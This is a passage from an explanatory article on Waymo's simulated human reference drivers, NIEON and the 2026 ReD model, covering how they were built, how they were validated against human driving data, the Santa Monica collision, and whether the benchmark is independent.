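Annotating recordings by hand is slow and partly subjective, so the paper also sketches an automatic version. A machine-learning model trained on driving data predicts where another car will be one second later, as a range of positions with probabilities. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. An outcome with a probability of one half scores about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.6. The surprise then feeds an accumulator:

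dA/dt = k·s(t) + λ·A(t) + noise

Here A is the accumulated evidence, s is the surprise, k sets how strongly surprise counts, and λ sets how quickly old evidence fades. The simulated driver acts when A reaches 1. The paper demonstrates this on a single simulated cut-in. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) developed the surprise measures further and proposed using them to evaluate automated vehicles and as part of the driving system itself.

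### NIEON and the fatal collisions in Chandler

The straight-line model supplies the response times for NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". In the 2022 paper, a driver meets this description if he looks through the windscreen towards the road ahead throughout the conflict and shows no sign of sleepiness or intoxication. The paper covers only the timing of the driver's response, so a simulation also needs a model of how he brakes or swerves.

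Waymo calls NIEON a high benchmark because every human driver sometimes looks away from the road and NIEON never does. This is fair, but NIEON's response times come from ordinary people. Some of the 36 drivers may have been daydreaming with their eyes on the road, which cannot be detected on video, and the quickest drivers may be missing because nearly all the events were near-crashes. Both would make the benchmark slower, while excluding drivers who did not respond at all makes it faster.

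Engström is the third of four authors of the study that compares NIEON with the Waymo Driver in fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, started from reconstructions of fatal collisions that human drivers had over ten years in the area around Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They looked at the responder, the road user who had to react to someone else's dangerous move. In simulation, they replaced the responder with the Waymo Driver and then with NIEON. There were 16 conflicts:

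| | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe and did not improve the sixth. The Waymo Driver and NIEON differed by only two prevented collisions, a gap too small to show much by itself. The injury figures are more informative because they also reflect reductions in impact speed. With the Waymo Driver, 7% of the original injury risk remained, compared with 16% for NIEON. Scanlon and colleagues also report that the Waymo Driver did better on injury risk in every simulated event.

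The high success rates of both do not show that either would prevent most fatal crashes. The sample contains only conflicts in which the original responder failed to avoid a collision, so almost any alert replacement should do better. It also leaves out crashes that the replaced vehicle would have started itself. Scanlon and colleagues measured collision avoidance, which they distinguish from conflict avoidance, meaning staying out of the dangerous situation.

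### The collision in Santa Monica

That distinction became a public issue on 23 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to "our peer-reviewed model", a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model. The timing suggests it was NIEON, since the paper on its successor, ReD, did not appear until June.

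If the car and the modelled human both braked at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, braking about a quarter of a second earlier would account for the gap between 6 mph and 14 mph. The attentive drivers in the rear-end recordings differed from one another by much more than that. Waymo gave a single speed for "a human driver", with no range, so the figure sounds more precise than the research behind it.

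Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on self-driving car safety, objected to the comparison itself. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, associates Waymo's argument with NIEON and points out that such a model measures the response to a child who has already appeared, not whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand. He considers these models useful but insufficient for judging negligence. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, called for Waymo to release its video.

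The circumstances partly support Koopman's objection. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was travelling well below the 25 mph limit, but the collision happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

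Starting speed matters a lot in this crash. Equal braking over an equal distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it from about 16 mph. At 15 mph, it would probably have stopped short of the girl. A human who reacted more slowly than the Waymo Driver, but had already slowed down because of the children, might also have avoided her.

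Engström and colleagues had acknowledged this limit in 2022, writing that their model could not represent a driver who slows down or pays closer attention because of early warning signs. They suggested reference models of conflict avoidance as future research. When Waymo announced ReD, it said the newer model can represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. Waymo did not mention Santa Monica or revise the 14 mph figure in that announcement.

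## The Reference Driver model published in 2026

In June 2026, Schumann and colleagues published a model in *Nature Communications* that Waymo calls ReD, short for Reference Driver. It simulates when a driver responds to a conflict, whether the driver brakes or steers and how hard, and any change of plan during the response. NIEON covers only the timing of the response, but in some conflicts the choice of manoeuvre matters more. When an oncoming car drifts over the centre line, for example, steering towards the kerb may save the driver or cause the crash, depending on whether the other car turns back.

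Julian Schumann of Delft University of Technology wrote the software. Engström conceived the project, supervised it and is the paper's corresponding author.

### Active inference and expected free energy

ReD is based on active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that agents act to minimise surprise. The theory treats preferences as a kind of expectation. A fish, for example, expects to be in water and behaves accordingly. In the same sense, a collision surprises a driver because it is far from what the driver wants.

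An agent that can plan ahead chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

G = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value), summed over every moment of the plan

A plan has high pragmatic value when it is expected to lead to what the agent prefers, and high epistemic value when it is expected to yield information that reduces uncertainty. A driver who slows down to see past a parked van gives up some pragmatic value to gain epistemic value.

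ReD represents the driver's preferences as probabilities. Pragmatic value is the average logarithm of these probabilities over what the driver expects to observe. For speed, the preferences form a bell curve around the initial speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second, so a driver going x metres per second too slowly loses x² / (2 × 0.5²) = 2x² points at each time step. Standing still loses 450 points for a driver who wants to travel at 15 metres per second and 1,250 for one who wants to travel at 25. Driving in the opposite lane loses 1,000. This helps explain why the model usually brakes at low speeds and often swerves at high ones, although harsh braking and steering are also penalised. A collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second loses 10,000 points, and leaving the road loses 15,000.

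ReD builds on an earlier model of everyday driving. In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström and colleagues used it to simulate a driver passing an object that blocks the view, and a driver dividing glances between the road and a second task. In both situations, the driver has to balance making progress against finding out more, and the model did this by minimising expected free energy. But it had no mechanism to delay its responses, so in an emergency it would have reacted faster than any person.

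### One cycle of the model

The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds. Each step goes like this:

1. The program estimates where the other vehicle is and how fast it is moving, in the form of 75 slightly different guesses. For a vehicle straight ahead it relies on looming, and the simulated driver cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second.
2. It projects each guess six seconds ahead and adds random changes in speed and steering. It favours futures in which the other vehicle obeys traffic norms, such as staying in its lane. Once the vehicle breaks a norm, this bias weakens and the predictions spread out.
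3. It calculates surprise, which is the gap between the best possible pragmatic value and the value it now expects from the current plan. It adds a fixed fraction of this surprise to a running total.
4. If the total is below 1, the simulated driver keeps the current plan and extends it by one step. If the total reaches 1, the program searches for a new plan. It generates 100 random plans, then 100 more that resemble the best ten, and so on for ten rounds.
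5. The simulated driver carries out the first action of the plan. Moving between the accelerator and the brake takes 0.2 seconds, because people use the same foot for both.

ReD's accumulator resembles the one sketched for NIEON, but the surprise it adds up measures how bad the current plan has become, rather than how improbable an event was. An unlikely but harmless event therefore triggers nothing.

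Schumann and colleagues illustrate the cycle with two cars travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard:

| Time since the car ahead braked | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.6 s | The simulated driver perceives the braking |
| 1.2 s | Accumulated surprise reaches the threshold, and the new plan is emergency braking |
| 1.4 s | The foot has changed pedals and the car starts to slow |

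This run was slower than most. Across the simulations, response times were about one second for gaps of up to 1.5 seconds.

### Tests against human drivers

In the first test, the researchers simulated a car braking ahead in 28 combinations of speed and gap. They ran each combination 32 times because the model's predictions and plans are partly random. They compared its response times with averages Engström had pooled from older experiments, and its braking strength with recordings of real rear-end emergencies. Like people, the simulated driver responded later at longer gaps and braked harder in more urgent situations. It collided only at the shortest gap, half a second, for which there is no human data. There is also too little human data to check whether it swerves instead of braking in the same situations as people do.

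The second test used an experiment at the University of Leeds. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, describe how 64 people drove a fixed simulator at 40 mph for about 13 minutes before an oncoming car left its lane. If they did nothing, the cars would collide 5.15 seconds later. Each participant met only one of three versions, so nobody could anticipate the event:

| Path of the oncoming car | Escape route | Participants who crashed |
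|---|---|---|
| Steep: crosses the participant's lane towards the kerb | Towards the road centre | 2 of 21 |
| Medium: heads straight at the participant | None that is clear in time | 19 of 22 |
| Shallow: stays near the centre line | Towards the kerb | 1 of 21 |

The three people who avoided the oncoming car in the medium version steered towards the centre without braking, and two of them then ran off the road. Earlier researchers had called it irrational to steer in the direction the oncoming car was already moving. Johnson and colleagues think that judgement relies on hindsight. If the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane, these three drivers would probably have hit it, and several who crashed would have escaped.

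Schumann and colleagues ran a mirrored copy of each version 64 times. The simulated driver reliably escaped the steep and shallow incursions, on the same side as people did. In the medium version it collided in 82.3% of runs, close to the 86% for human drivers. Its predictions for the oncoming car were so spread out, and so biased towards the car returning to its lane, that no plan looked clearly better in time. The limited search for plans also contributed, as collisions fell to 51.6% of runs when the researchers let the simulated driver evaluate ten times as many plans.

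The model matched people's steering times less closely. People steered sooner in the shallow version than in the steep one, but the model did not reproduce this difference. In the shallow version, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many people in the steep version braked first and steered only at the end, whereas the model relied more on steering.

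The researchers had adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit these two scenarios. They kept the same settings for the third test, which was based on a simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues in Guelph, Canada. In that study, a car turns right on red into the participant's path. In one variant, the car waits at the stop line and pulls out when the participant is about four seconds away. In the other, it crosses the line without stopping when the participant is about 1.5 seconds from the intersection. Schumann and colleagues ran each variant 96 times and compared the results with the first responses of 26 people. Like the participants, the simulated driver usually avoided the car that had stopped but often hit the one that had not. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'.

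This is the strongest evidence for the model, because a model that only reproduces the data it was adjusted to may have learned nothing general. However, the intersection was not entirely new to the model. The researchers had written in a norm for it, that the turning car should yield, and the result depends on that norm. They also tested simpler versions of the model, each with one mechanism removed:

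| Mechanism removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Accumulation of surprise | Responds much too fast, and brakes to a halt in the path of most shallow incursions |
| Random variation in predictions | Avoids every oncoming and turning car |
| Traffic norms | Avoids nearly every turning car, but is far too cautious in ordinary traffic |
| Looming, or only its detection threshold | Brakes too early when the gap is long |
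| Time to change pedals | Brakes about 0.2 seconds sooner |
| Epistemic value | Little change |

The simulated driver crashed at the intersection because it assumed that other drivers could be trusted. Without that assumption, it would have outperformed the human drivers there. Ordinary driving depends on the same assumption, which plausibly explains why attentive people crash.

The last row of the table weakens the case for active inference. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without epistemic value their model resembles a standard engineering method, in which a controller plans ahead under uncertainty and minimises an objective function. They keep epistemic value because it changes behaviour when the driver's view is limited. In the emergencies in the three tests, though, the accumulator, the norms and the noisy predictions produce most of the model's behaviour, and a researcher could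 adopt all of them without accepting Friston's theory.

Another way to build a simulated driver is to train a model on recorded driving. The researchers tested one such machine-learning model, ADAPT, in the oncoming-car scenario. It matched human behaviour poorly, probably because emergencies are rare in the data such models learn from.

### Limits and Waymo's description of ReD

Schumann and colleagues tuned thirteen settings by hand, trying only three or four values for most of them. The results depend heavily on two settings, the rate at which surprise accumulates and the penalty for a collision. The researchers call hand-tuning impractical at scale.

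The other vehicle in the simulations follows a fixed path and, unlike a real driver, never reacts. Johnson and colleagues suggest that an early swerve towards the kerb may prompt an oncoming driver to turn back. In a related project, *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues extend an earlier active inference model to two drivers who respond to each other.

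None of the tests includes a pedestrian. The model's perceptual limits apply to objects straight ahead, and the researchers write that someone stepping into the street would require additional measures of motion. The published tests therefore do not support using the model to judge a collision like the one in Santa Monica.

The three tests also do not examine Waymo's claim that ReD can stay out of conflicts, because each begins with another vehicle creating one. Support for that claim comes from the earlier model of everyday driving and from supplementary simulations with a limited view. Schumann and colleagues expect their prediction method to struggle with the more complex roads and interactions that precede a conflict.

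Waymo's description of ReD differs most from the paper's about rules. Waymo said that ReD is "fully automated" rather than reliant on "manual, hand-coded rules and human annotations", and could potentially run on thousands of scenarios. But the researchers chose by hand which traffic norms to include in each scenario. They thought it was feasible to derive a general set of norms from map data, but did not build one, to save computing time.

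Both descriptions could be accurate. NIEON's response times require an annotator to decide when a conflict became surprising, and ReD calculates surprise by itself, so Waymo may have meant only that this step is now automatic. Or Waymo's internal version may already contain general norms. Waymo presented the published model and ReD as the same thing. If they differ, researchers who test the released code are not testing the benchmark that Waymo uses.

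### Whether ReD is a careful and competent driver

Waymo describes ReD as a model of a "careful and competent" human. International rules use nearly the same phrase for the standard an automated system must meet. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a working paper from the UN body that drafts vehicle regulations, treats the competent and careful driver as a general point of comparison. It does not presume that any one method of applying the concept is better than others, and says manufacturers should explain theirs.

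A survey of such models, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving very well in critical situations. It warns that a less skilled driver could be an unsatisfactory reference. Like NIEON, ReD is never distracted. But the researchers fitted it to the typical behaviour of volunteers, aged 22 to 82 in the Leeds study, and did not select them for skill or caution. ReD is therefore better described as an attentive, ordinary driver.

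There is a good argument for such a benchmark. A reference driver who escaped the medium incursion every time would need knowledge of the other car's path that no human has, and would make unavoidable crashes look like failures. But this does not show that the average attentive driver is the right standard. The researchers could have fitted the same model to the best quarter of drivers, or to people with long crash-free records.

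Two earlier official models of a competent and careful driver did not always behave like one. Both are in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested them on 38 near-crashes in which a real driver had braked for a car cutting in. One model usually braked later than the human, by a median of half a second, and crashed in three events where the human had avoided a crash. The other usually braked earlier, by a median of 0.7 seconds, sometimes in response to small movements that a competent driver would ignore.

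Olleja and colleagues, two of whom are long-standing collaborators of Engström, did not test ReD. They conclude that developers should check a benchmark against real near-crashes and crashes, and compare its timing as well as its outcomes. Schumann and colleagues did compare timing, manoeuvres and outcomes, which is more validation than the regulation's models had, but their detailed comparisons come from simulators and they did not replay individual real emergencies. Olleja and colleagues also believed that the drivers in their recordings were about average or worse, and argued that a competent model should therefore respond earlier than those drivers did. A model fitted to average response times would not meet that standard.

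Careful driving also involves much more than the last few seconds before a crash. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulation tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting the rest of good driving. ReD's published tests have the same narrow focus.

### The benchmark's independence

Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Waymo, and the company funded part of Schumann's research at Delft. The authors disclose two US patent applications that may cover the techniques. Engström helped to produce or compile the human data for the first two tests, but he had no part in the study that supplied the intersection data.

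Waymo helped to write its own benchmark, so it has an incentive to make it easy to beat. The published results do not suggest that this happened. The simulated driver's late steering in the shallow incursion makes the benchmark easier, but it hit the non-stopping car slightly less often than people did, which makes the benchmark harder. The settings that outsiders cannot see are more of a concern. Evaluating more plans cut collisions in the medium incursion by 31 percentage points, so the choice of how many plans to evaluate affects how good the reference driver is. In its announcement, Waymo did not give the settings it uses internally or any results comparing the Waymo Driver with ReD.

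Waymo bases its case for trusting the model on peer review, the release of the research code, and its work with regulators and standards organisations, such as the engineering body SAE, towards agreement on how to use such models. The code is the most useful of these for outsiders, who can rerun the tests and change the settings, although the licence does not allow commercial use. Peer reviewers assessed the science in the paper, not how Waymo applies the model to its own cars.

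The model has received little outside assessment so far. Friston called the research "a remarkable piece of work" in comments that Waymo published, but he created the theory behind it and was not reporting a test of his own. Press coverage such as Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* largely repeated the company's description.

Evidence on how often Waymo's cars crash does not depend on a simulated driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This figure describes Waymo's overall record, not any particular crash.
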